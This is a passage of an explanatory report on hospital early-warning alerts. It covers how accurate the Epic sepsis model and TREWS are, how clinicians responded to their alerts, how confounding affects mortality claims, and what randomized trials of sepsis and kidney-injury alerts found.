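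The 60% sensitivity overstates the model's performance, though. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores during the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gave no usable warning for them, it flagged about 42% of the sepsis cases there in time.

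Sepsis-3 also counts only patients whose doctors ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so the study can't show whether the model would catch untreated sepsis. Staff at all four systems were seeing version 2's alerts, so an alert might have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a sepsis case. The sepsis rate didn't change when version 2 arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

Even a correct warning may come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read eight real sepsis cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The median warning times at Emory and MetroHealth were shorter. However, eight written cases are a small sample, and clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading about a case than on a ward.

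### Accuracy per patient and accuracy per prediction

The table gives two very different PPVs for the same model. The per-encounter figure includes each patient once, and an alert counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis later in the stay. The per-prediction figure includes every score above the threshold, and a score counts as correct only if sepsis begins within four hours.

Version 2 produces a score every 15 minutes. If a patient's score crosses the threshold 20 hours before sepsis begins and stays above it, an evaluation per encounter counts one correct alert, while an evaluation per prediction counts 80 scores, of which only the last 16, from the final four hours, are correct. A patient who stays above the threshold for 20 hours and never develops sepsis adds one false alert to the encounter count and 80 to the prediction count.

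Neither figure matches what staff experience. Few hospitals would interrupt a nurse every 15 minutes about the same patient, so the 2% to 4% figure is too pessimistic. But the 13% to 26% figure includes alerts that staff could not have recognized as correct. In Oregon, a quarter of the correct first alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis. A nurse who examined the patient that day would probably have found nothing wrong and concluded that the alert was false.

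*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model in silent mode on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area. The hospitals used the general version, which was not tuned to local patients. Scored per patient, the model had an AUROC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 14.5%. When each prediction was scored separately, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

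Part of the gap comes from using the patient's outcome to choose which score to count. For patients with sepsis, the per-patient method took the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it took the highest score of the whole stay. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so many of them had few scores that could produce a false alert, even though the method covered their whole stay.

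The mix of patients can also make a model look better. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Version 2's AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of its apparent performance came from distinguishing seriously ill patients from those well enough to go home, which emergency staff can usually do without help.

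This may explain why Tufts' per-prediction result was so much worse than others. Tufts calculated its per-prediction AUROC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, so each calculation compared patients who were still in hospital at the same point in their stay. Wong, Currey and colleagues found per-prediction AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight. Both studies used tuned models, however, so tuning could also explain the difference. Nobody has compared the tuned and general versions on the same patients using Tufts' method.

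### What happened when Tufts simulated muted alerts

Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it first appears so that staff don't get repeats. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this for version 2. They found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining alerts were still false.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight-hour muting at Tufts, the per-prediction AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. They think patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert first, which mutes later alerts that would have been correct. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at 1:00. A nurse finds nothing wrong, and the software mutes the alert until 9:00. If the patient starts to deteriorate at 6:00, the score may rise sharply, but no new alert appears for three hours.

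The 0.53 may overstate the damage. The nurse in this example still remembers the 1:00 alert and may be watching the patient more closely, but the calculation uses only the software's output. The result also comes from a simulation of the untuned model, so it doesn't show that muting harms patients. It does suggest that a hospital should test its alerts with the muting it plans to use, because validating the raw scores may mean testing a tool that staff never see. A hospital could also allow a new alert during the muted period if the score rises much further, though neither study tested this.

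### How much deference each version deserved

A doctor can follow a sepsis alert by treating the patient or by checking them for sepsis. At Michigan, version 1 produced about seven false alerts for every true one, so treating every flagged patient without a check would have made sense only if the benefit of treating a case was more than seven times the harm of treating someone without sepsis. Even checking was hard to justify, and doctors at Michigan who ignored the alert were mostly right. Kamran and colleagues' results imply that the alert should not have made a doctor more suspicious if they had seen no reason to suspect sepsis, and a doctor who had already ordered antibiotics learned nothing from it.

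At MetroHealth, alerts from the same version of the model warranted a prompt response, because a pharmacist could use them to speed up treatment and each patient triggered only one. How far clinicians should defer to an alert depends partly on who receives it and what that person can do.

A patient is worth checking when their score on a tuned version 2 first crosses the threshold. At the PPVs in the four-system study, staff would check four to eight patients for each one who develops sepsis. If each check takes ten minutes, they would spend 40 to 80 minutes per case, which seems reasonable for such a dangerous illness. Rechecking patients at every score above the threshold to find sepsis in the next four hours would take 24 to 69 checks per case, or 4 to 11½ hours. Repeated alerts about a patient whose condition hasn't changed therefore deserve much less attention than the first. None of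 these figures would justify giving antibiotics based on the score alone.

The absence of an alert from either version deserves little weight. At Michigan, about 4% of all patients in the analysis developed sepsis, compared with about 2% of those version 2 didn't flag. A nurse who is worried about a patient should not dismiss that concern because there is no alert.

There is much less evidence about what staff did with these alerts than about how accurate the alerts were. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) summarizes a talk in which Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health, said that the Epic model had produced more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023 and that staff acknowledged only 13% of its alerts. AgileMD makes eCART, the rival tool that Yale adopted, and its summary doesn't explain what counted as an acknowledgement or how many alerts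 were correct.

Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that staff were wrong. If 12% of the alerts were correct, as at Michigan, staff with perfect judgement might have acted on only about 12% of them. An acknowledgement also shows only that someone saw the alert. Clinicians answered most of the alerts from another sepsis system, TREWS, so not all sepsis software has such a low rate.

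## TREWS: a sepsis alert that most clinicians answered

At five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area, clinicians responded to 89% of the alerts from a sepsis model called TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System). *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual response rate for clinical alerts at 6% to 45%. Clinicians also record in TREWS whether they think the patient has sepsis, so researchers can compare these judgements with what later happened to the patient.

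### What clinicians see

TREWS calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history. It leaves out antibiotics, so a doctor's prescription cannot raise the score, unlike in the first Epic model. The doctor's suspicion may still affect the score through the laboratory results, since doctors order more tests when they are worried.

When the score crosses the threshold, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list without interrupting anyone. Clicking it opens a page that lists the measurements behind the alert, with stars beside the most influential ones, and shows which sepsis treatments the patient has had. The clinician can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. A nurse can also look at the alert first and pass it on if the patient seems confused or has signs of a new infection.

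*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how one of the hospitals, a community hospital with 285 beds, introduced TREWS. The system replaced a rule-based pop-up that one doctor called "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test, even after the doctor had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis. Clinicians there told the developers they wanted to be able to verify alerts, so the developers made TREWS alert only once the record contained a sign of organ dysfunction.

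This gave doctors less warning time than a prediction model is supposed to provide, but those who went to the bedside could find signs of illness.

The developers used the same model at every hospital but set each hospital's threshold from its own past patients, aiming to catch 80% of sepsis cases. They ran the alert in the background to see how many patients it would flag, then tried it with some staff. Educators, including clinicians from the hospitals, explained the tool to staff and recruited supporters on the wards. Because all the hospitals received this whole package, we can't tell from the results which parts mattered.

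### How many alerts clinicians answered

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them. It flagged 8,033 of the 9,805 visits in which the researchers later identified sepsis, a sensitivity of 82%. Clinicians answered 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed 38% of the alerts they answered.

Clinicians agreed with 38% of the TREWS alerts they answered. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* cites this figure as evidence that TREWS raises few false alarms, but the researchers later counted sepsis in 25% of flagged patients. That is still about twice the share for the first Epic model at Michigan, even though sepsis was more than three times as common there.

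The alerts were also infrequent enough for clinicians to answer. The hospitals joined at different times, and the totals work out to about 13 alerts per hospital per day. The 1,965 clinicians who responded to alerts answered an average of 14 each during the study.

Henry and colleagues studied who answered promptly among clinicians whose sepsis patients had no antibiotics ordered yet. Emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely than others to answer within three hours, and so were clinicians who had answered another TREWS alert in the past month. Clinicians were 6% less likely to answer within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the past day. This may be a small effect of alert fatigue in a system that sends far fewer alerts than most.

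### Scrutiny or obedience

Clinicians rejected 62% of the alerts they opened, so they were not simply obeying the software. They may instead have been clearing alerts from the screen without much thought, a possibility the breakdown below helps to test. The first row comes from the adoption study, and the second is the totals minus the first row.

| Researchers' later finding | Alerts answered | Confirmed | Dismissed |
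|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 7,603 | 5,388 (71%) | 2,215 (29%) |
| No sepsis | 20,640 | 5,256 (25%) | 15,384 (75%) |

Clinicians confirmed 38% of alerts overall, including 71% of those about patients with sepsis and 25% of the others. Both rates would have been about 38% if they had confirmed alerts at random, so they could tell the two groups apart to a useful degree. About half of the patients whose alerts they confirmed had sepsis, compared with one in eight of those whose alerts they dismissed.

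These percentages probably overstate the clinicians' accuracy, because the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders that suggest a doctor suspected infection. A doctor who confirms an alert is likely to order blood cultures and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case. If a doctor wrongly dismisses an alert and never places those orders, the mistake can appear in the table as a correct dismissal.

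Some dismissals may look worse than they were because of timing. Doctors responding to a TREWS alert indicate whether the patient has sepsis at that moment. If a doctor correctly answered no and the patient developed sepsis the next day, that answer appears in the table as a mistake.

A confirmation also doesn't show that the alert changed the doctor's mind, because nobody recorded what the doctor thought beforehand. To study the alert's influence on treatment, the researchers kept only patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. After a few further exclusions, 3,775 of the 8,033 flagged sepsis patients remained.

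Over-reliance is most likely among the 5,256 confirmed alerts about patients without sepsis. Some of those patients may have received antibiotics they didn't need. Henry and colleagues could not measure over-prescribing and left it to later research, so the adoption study covers the possible benefits of following TREWS but omits one of the main harms.

### Which true alerts clinicians dismissed

To study wrong dismissals, the researchers used a stricter definition of a true case. They included only sepsis patients whose alerts clinicians had answered within three hours and who then received antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or moved to other care. Clinicians had dismissed the alerts for 712 of these 2,463 patients (29%). All 712 started antibiotics within a day of the alert, so in many cases the doctor had probably either recognized the sepsis later or treated an infection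 without considering it sepsis.

After adjustment for other factors, clinicians were 46% more likely to dismiss a true alert when the patient's acute severity was above average. This is the most worrying result, because a delay could harm these patients most. Henry and colleagues suggest that another serious illness can hide sepsis or seem to explain its symptoms.

Clinicians were also 28% more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient had at most one of three typical signs: an abnormal temperature, an abnormal white blood cell count and a raised lactate level. This difference appeared only after adjustment. Clinicians were 31% less likely to wrongly dismiss alerts about patients over 70 than alerts about younger patients, perhaps because they are more cautious with older people.

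Clinicians dismissed alerts about 20% more often in the evening and at night. Emergency departments are often crowded then, and dismissing an alert may be quicker than confirming it and completing the paperwork. The researchers found little sign of another reason they had suspected, that some doctors wanted to avoid the large volumes of fluid in the standard sepsis protocol, which can harm patients with heart or kidney disease.

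Emergency clinicians dismissed true alerts less than half as often as other clinicians, and clinicians with recent experience using TREWS dismissed them about a third less often. Both groups may have been better at recognizing sepsis, or they may just have been more willing to click "confirm." The analysis can't distinguish these explanations because it included only patients with sepsis. If experienced clinicians also confirmed more false alerts, then experience made them more compliant but didn't necessarily improve their judgement.

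### How clinicians came to trust it

For the 2022 study, researchers interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at the community hospital who had all used TREWS for at least six months. None of them fully understood the model. It combined many measurements using patterns learned from past patients, but some thought it checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits, as the old pop-up did.

This didn't bother them much. They didn't expect knowing the model's reasoning in a particular case to change their decision, and they had little time to study the starred measurements. They had learned what to expect from TREWS by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patient. Many had also started using it because a colleague or department head recommended it.

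The clinicians did care about outside evidence. One emergency doctor wanted to know which patients the developers had tested the model on and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. The question was sensible because the Epic model's accuracy varied so much between hospitals. The answer would also be more useful to a doctor deciding whether to follow an alert than a description of the algorithm.

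The doctors said that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but would not sway them. People do not always know how much an automated aid influences them. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated their automated aid and still followed it when it was wrong. The dismissal figures are better evidence than the doctors' own accounts that these clinicians kept their independence. Still, several interviewees worried that others would stop assessing patients for themselves, and one claimed to have seen it happen.

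Clinicians said that trial results would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, as would seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. A doctor whose shift ends soon after dismissing an alert may never learn whether the patient developed sepsis, so hospitals that want clinicians' trust in alerts to match the alerts' accuracy would need to tell them what happened to those patients.

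Henry and colleagues interviewed only clinicians who agreed to take part, at one hospital where uptake was high. They acknowledge that other hospitals may be less receptive. Clinicians at the study hospital could also question the developers directly and see the tool change in response, which few buyers of commercial software can expect.

### Did confirming alerts save lives?

The Johns Hopkins researchers also compared deaths among 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports an adjusted difference of 3.3 percentage points, and Freethink reports a relative difference of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it.

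Confirming an alert could plausibly help by leading to earlier treatment. In the adoption study, doctors ordered antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours sooner when the alert was confirmed promptly, again after adjustment. But a doctor who is already convinced that a patient has sepsis will tend to confirm the alert and order antibiotics at about the same time, even if the alert did not influence the decision to treat.

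The main problem is that clinicians chose which alerts to confirm. If they more often confirmed alerts about patients who were likely to survive anyway, patients with confirmed alerts would do better even if confirming had no effect. This is called confounding, where some other factor affects both whether a clinician confirms an alert and what happens to the patient.

Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis. Of these, 720 have straightforward cases, with a fever and an obvious infection, and 10% of them die. The other 280 also have a complicated illness that makes the sepsis harder to recognize, and 30% of them die. Doctors confirm alerts for two-thirds of the straightforward patients but fewer than half of the complicated ones. Suppose also that confirming an alert has no effect on the risk of death in either group.

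| | Straightforward cases | Complicated cases | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed | 480 patients, 48 deaths | 120 patients, 36 deaths | 84 of 600 (14%) |
| Alert not confirmed | 240 patients, 24 deaths | 160 patients, 48 deaths | 72 of 400 (18%) |

Mortality is four points lower among the confirmed patients, close to the reported difference, although the alert saved nobody.

The real doctors did dismiss more true alerts about severely ill patients, as in this example. But they dismissed fewer about older patients, who are generally more likely to die, and that would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The researchers adjusted for patients' severity and symptoms, which removes confounding to the extent that the records capture those differences. One interviewee said that TREWS "can't help you with what it can't see," and an adjustment that uses the same records can't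 account for what a doctor sees at the bedside and nobody writes down.

Freethink gives another example of confounding, in which an overwhelmed team leaves alerts unanswered and also gives worse care. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, replied that such environmental factors had little effect on clinicians' responses. In the adoption study, the time of day changed how often clinicians answered alerts by only 2% or 3%, which supports Adams. But clinicians wrongly dismissed alerts more often in the evening and at night, so the study supports him less on how they answered.

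Even a perfect adjustment would measure only the benefit of confirming an alert over not confirming it. A hospital deciding whether to install TREWS needs to know how its patients would do without the system, and some doctors would have recognized the sepsis just as quickly on their own. MetroHealth's randomized study of the first Epic model avoided both problems by showing staff the alerts for only some of the flagged patients.

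Later accounts often treat this association as causal. Cleveland Clinic (2025) wrote that the model's performance and high adoption "led to an 18% relative reduction in mortality." The results are consistent with TREWS saving lives, but they don't show that it did or how many lives it saved.

### The FDA clearance

Suchi Saria, one of the developers of TREWS, founded Bayesian Health to sell the technology. The company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, on 6 March 2025, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. The agency cleared the company's Sepsis Flagging Device on 30 April 2026. Bayesian Health (2026) described this as the first clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor.

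The clearance means the FDA found the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. That product gives a single score to patients whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Bayesian's device has a harder task because it repeatedly checks all adult patients, most of whom have no sign of sepsis.

The FDA (2026) summary describes a test of the device on 7,732 visits to four hospitals. Doctors reviewed the records of every patient who might have had sepsis and found 233 cases. The device flagged 185 of them within 24 hours of onset, a sensitivity of 79.4%. It did not flag 89.5% of the patients without sepsis. The study's preset target required the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 80%, but it was 74.2%. The FDA still cleared the device based on its overall performance.

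Only 221 of the 1,895 flags (11.7%) were correct, with seven to eight false flags for every true one. Many patients were flagged more than once. About 19% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would check around five patients to find each case. That rate justifies checking a patient promptly after a first flag, but not starting treatment on the flag alone. Under its approved use, the device should not be the sole basis for deciding that a patient has sepsis.

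CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that company officials call the device the first cleared AI device that detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it. But the sensitivity figure also counts flags that appeared up to 24 hours after sepsis began, and the summary doesn't give how many came before a doctor suspected it. The test also measured only the device's accuracy, not how staff would respond to the flags or whether patients would benefit. Saria seems to accept this limitation. In MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives*, she calls clearance "only the floor" and says that a tool has to change what clinicians do before it can improve outcomes.

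### Reports from other hospitals, and who stands to gain

Most of the evidence about TREWS comes from people or institutions with a financial interest in it. Saria and Johns Hopkins University each own part of Bayesian Health. Under a licence agreement, they and Katharine Henry, lead author on the adoption and interview studies, are entitled to a share of revenue. They disclosed these interests, and Johns Hopkins reviewed and approved the arrangement. These interests don't make the results wrong, but they make independent replication more valuable.

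Cleveland Clinic has also invested in the company and says it may benefit from future sales. Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor* reports that the hospital system has supported the company since its development. By September 2025, thirteen Cleveland Clinic hospitals were using the software. A pilot involving more than 3,330 patients at one of them, Fairview Hospital, compared the software's alerts with those of an older rule-based tool. The clinic reported that false alerts fell tenfold and that the software identified 46% more sepsis cases and flagged seven times as many cases before patients received antibiotics.

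If those figures hold up, the new alerts deserve much more attention than the old ones did. But the clinic published only the ratios, so a sevenfold rise could be from 2 cases to 14 or from 50 to 350. The comparison also covered only the alerts and didn't report results for patients.

MemorialCare, another health system, also uses the software. James Leo, the chief medical officer of its Physician Society, told MedCity News that adoption in the emergency department had reached 90%. He also said that mortality was 3.6 percentage points lower "when providers engage" with a flag, and that patients got antibiotics in half the time when clinicians engaged within an hour.

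The 3.6-point difference is close to the Johns Hopkins result but adds little support for it, because clinicians at MemorialCare also chose which flags to engage with. Leo also did not say whether the figure accounted for how ill the patients were. MemorialCare plans to extend the software across its whole system, and it could get better evidence by choosing at random which units get the software first, as the Dutch intensive care trial did with drug alerts. It could then compare deaths among all sepsis patients in units with and without the software, whether or not anyone answered the flags.

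## Do alerts help patients? Trials in sepsis and kidney injury, and automatic calls to response teams

An alert can correctly identify a patient's illness, and doctors can do what it recommends, without the patient benefiting. The alert is useful only if the patient does better than they would have without it. For that to happen, staff must act sooner than they would have anyway, and acting sooner must help.

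Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom have the illness. Doctors are already treating 25 of them. They act on the alert for 10 of the other 15, and earlier treatment saves one of those 10. The alert was correct for 40 patients and might be logged as followed for 35, but it saved one life. To measure how many lives an alert saves, researchers need a comparison group of similar patients whose doctors never saw it. The comparison of deaths for TREWS lacked such a group, but several randomized trials have had one.

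### The SCREEN trial

SCREEN, the largest trial of a sepsis alert, ran in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021 and was published in JAMA in 2025. It included 60,055 patients on ordinary wards, according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews.

Its alert used qSOFA, a much simpler rule than the Epic model or TREWS. The alert went off when a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

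The alert appeared as a pop-up in the record and on a device carried by the ward's charge nurse, according to *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021). It prompted the nurse to notify a doctor and the doctor to assess the patient for sepsis. Both had to acknowledge the alert, with targets of 15 minutes for nurses and 30 for doctors, and managers could follow their response times on a live dashboard. Treatment was left to the doctors' judgement, and the hospitals did not monitor whether they gave what was recommended.

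Doctors acknowledged the alert for 72% of flagged patients and nurses for 73%. To see how much the alert changed care, the researchers ran it in silent mode on other wards. Of the patients it flagged, 14% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 7% when they couldn't. For a lactate test, the figures were 14% and 10%. Patients whose alerts were visible were also more likely to have blood cultures (60% against 50%) and to receive new antibiotics (81% against 72%) at some point on the ward.

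For every 100 flagged patients, doctors acknowledged the alert for 72 but gave early fluids to only about 8 more than they would have without alerts. Good judgement may explain some of this gap. Arabi and colleagues assumed when planning the trial that only half of the flagged patients would have sepsis, and doctors who examined a patient without sepsis were right to withhold treatment.

### How deaths could fall while the death rate stayed the same

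Within 90 days, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital on wards with visible alerts, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards with silent alerts. Yet the trial's main result was an adjusted relative risk of 0.85, a 15% reduction in the risk of death with visible alerts (confidence interval 7% to 23%).

Both figures can be right because of the way the trial introduced the alert. In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the new tool and switches to it at a randomly assigned time. All 45 wards began with silent alerts, and about every two months the hospitals made the alerts visible in five more wards. Most patients without visible alerts were therefore treated in the early months, while most patients with them were treated later, when the COVID-19 pandemic had filled the hospitals with sicker people. About 12% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19 on admission,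 compared with 5% of those without.

The invented figures below show the effect. In each period, the alert cuts the death rate by 15%.

| | Silent alerts | Visible alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Early period | 240 deaths among 8,000 patients (3.0%) | 51 deaths among 2,000 patients (2.55%) |
| Late period | 80 deaths among 2,000 patients (4.0%) | 272 deaths among 8,000 patients (3.4%) |
| Both periods | 320 deaths among 10,000 patients (3.2%) | 323 deaths among 10,000 patients (3.2%) |

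The totals are almost the same because the alert group contains more patients from the dangerous period. A fair analysis has to compare the groups within each period. SCREEN's statistical model did roughly this, adjusting for the ward, the period, the hospital and whether the ward was reserved for COVID-19 patients. Arabi and colleagues predicted that COVID-19 wards would be over-represented in the alert group. They published the model before the trial ended, so they could not have chosen the adjustment because it gave a favourable answer.

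The result still depends on that adjustment. No ward had visible alerts in the first period and every ward had them in the last, so neither period allows a direct comparison of wards with and without them. The hospitals also turned some wards into intensive care units during the pandemic, and the trial had to exclude them during that time. If the model overestimated or underestimated how much more dangerous the later months were, its estimate of the alert's effect would also be wrong.

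The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Data from before the trial suggested that flagged patients would account for about 48% of deaths. If the alert helped only those patients, deaths among them would have to fall by about 31% to reduce all deaths by 15%. Even the smallest effect in the confidence interval would require a fall of about 15% among them. These are large reductions to expect from a few more lactate tests and fluid infusions, although nurses may also have watched flagged patients more closely in ways the record did not capture.

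The alert was well worth answering if it prevented one death for every 206 patients screened, the figure given in Critical Care Reviews. About 15% of patients in the alert group triggered the alert, so staff would respond to about 30 patients for each death prevented. If each response took ten minutes, that would be about five hours of work.

### Possible harms in SCREEN

Some other outcomes were worse with visible alerts. The adjusted odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest were 24% higher, and the odds of starting dialysis or a similar kidney treatment were 20% higher. The odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often causes illness after antibiotic use, were 30% higher.

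The infections could be a real effect of treating more patients with antibiotics. The increase in dialysis is harder to interpret, since patients who survive sepsis may live long enough to need it. The increase in cardiac arrest calls is surprising if the alert was identifying patients before they collapsed. The later patients may have been sicker in ways the statistical model didn't account for, but the researchers used similar models for all these outcomes, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the harms for that reason and still fully trust the fall in deaths.

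There were signs of benefit besides the lower death rate. Fewer patients with visible alerts needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. All of these differences were small in absolute terms, as was the increase in the gut infection, which affected 0.6% of patients with visible alerts and 0.5% of the others.

### The smaller sepsis trials

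Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, combined seven randomized trials with 3,409 sepsis patients. Their search ended in June 2024, before SCREEN appeared. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from a 40% reduction to an 18% increase. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to recommend sepsis screening and that guideline groups should reconsider their advice. One such group, the international Surviving Sepsis Campaign, strongly recommends that all hospitals screen.

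The review's 16% is close to SCREEN's 15% but doesn't confirm it, because the review counted deaths among patients with sepsis, while SCREEN counted deaths among everyone on the ward, most of whom never triggered an alert. SCREEN's figure therefore implies a much larger effect on the patients with sepsis. The smaller trials are too imprecise to contradict SCREEN or to give it much support.

The sepsis trials cast doubt on the usual explanation that alerts save lives by speeding up antibiotics. In the four trials that measured it, patients in the alert groups received antibiotics an average of five minutes sooner. The research that Dutta and colleagues cite links each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality, so five minutes would reduce deaths by about 0.3%. Even a gain of 26 minutes, the most favourable end of the confidence interval, would reduce them by less than 2%. If sepsis alerts cut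 deaths by 15%, most of the benefit must come from something other than faster antibiotics.

### Kidney alerts that were correct but did not help

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients and is associated with a nearly tenfold increase in deaths in hospital. Because it causes no symptoms and doctors often miss it, many US health systems and Britain's National Health Service introduced alerts for it.

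Kidney injury alerts are much more accurate than sepsis alerts, at least in a narrow sense. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and the software checks laboratory results for that same rise, so its alerts are correct almost by definition.

In an early trial, Wilson and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 2,393 patients at the University of Pennsylvania to an alert or usual care. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of kidney alerts, reports that the alert changed neither their outcomes nor their treatment. Wilson then ran a larger trial in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven system, in which software randomly assigned 6,030 patients to a pop-up or a silent alert (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*).

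The pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's chart. Once a clinician had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, that clinician did not see it again for 48 hours. It linked to a set of low-risk orders, such as urine tests and scans. The accompanying training explained how the alert worked but included no treatment recommendations.

Doctors responded only slightly to the alerts. They added kidney injury to the problem list for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the usual-care group. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38% of the alert group and 35% of the usual-care group, although the linked orders did not include fluids. Kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group. The confidence interval ranged from a 7% reduction in risk to a 13% increase.

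Doctors who treated patients in both groups might have learned from the alerts to look for kidney injury in everyone, which would have hidden a benefit. The researchers expected some of this and enrolled 20% more patients to allow for it. If doctors had been learning this way, the difference between the groups would probably have shrunk as the trial went on, but it did not.

Wilson and colleagues also note that kidney injury has many causes and that no strategy has been proven to limit it. Even an alert that is always accurate may not be worth the interruption if responding to a true case brings almost no benefit.

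### More deaths at two hospitals

At the trial's two non-teaching hospitals, the alert seemed to do harm. Of the 379 patients in the alert group, 59 (15.6%) died within 14 days, compared with 33 of the 386 (8.6%) in the usual-care group. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, but chance could explain the difference.

In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson asks whether doctors were giving too much fluid or getting distracted, and says there is not "one clear culprit." Fluids are a plausible cause because they can overload a patient whose kidneys are failing, but the changes in care that the researchers measured did not seem to account for the deaths. If the alert had led doctors to treat the kidneys badly, it might also have increased dialysis or worsened kidney function, but it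 did not noticeably do either at these hospitals. Distraction would fit these results better, but nobody measured it.

The difference may also be a coincidence. Before the alert went live at the hospitals where the harm appeared, the researchers added a plan to compare the six hospitals, but they decided to group them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and some of those splits will probably show a large difference by chance. The researchers also did not adjust their confidence intervals for the number of comparisons. Another hospital had 20% fewer bad outcomes with the alert, and concluding from that result that the alert worked there would be just as risky.

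Still, 26 more deaths in a group of this size is too many to ignore. The ethics boards had let the researchers enrol patients without their consent, partly because the boards thought an alert was unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. An independent board reviewed the data during the trial, but it did not analyse the hospitals separately, so it could not have seen the pattern. A hospital system that installs one alert everywhere could miss the same problem if it looks only at its overall death rate.

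### Adding advice and specialists

One possible reason for these results is that the pop-up alerted doctors to the problem without advising them what to do. Wilson and his collaborators suspected that doctors needed recommendations for the individual patient, and tested this in seven hospitals. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 4,003 patients. The alert went to a "kidney action team" of a doctor and a pharmacist, who wrote specific advice about tests, fluids and drugs within an hour.

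The team wrote advice for every patient, and the software chose at random whether to deliver it. Doctors took 33.8% of the recommended actions when they received the advice and 24.3% when they didn't. So about seven in ten of the actions that doctors appeared to take on the team's advice would probably have happened anyway.

A trial at the University of Chicago went further and sent a kidney specialist to the bedside. Pharmacy Times' *Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) reports that a machine learning model identified 180 patients who were likely to develop kidney injury but did not yet have it. Half saw a specialist early, while the rest saw one only if their own doctors asked.

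| Trial | What the alert triggered | Outcome | With the intervention | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | A pop-up | Worsening, dialysis or death | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Aklilu and colleagues | Written advice from a doctor and a pharmacist | Worsening, dialysis or death | 19.8% | 18.4% |
| Chicago trial | A specialist's visit | Any kidney injury | 42% | 36% |

Chance could explain each of these differences. The Chicago trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit, but Aklilu and colleagues' trial makes a large benefit unlikely, because its confidence interval ran from 1.1 percentage points fewer bad outcomes to 3.8 points more.

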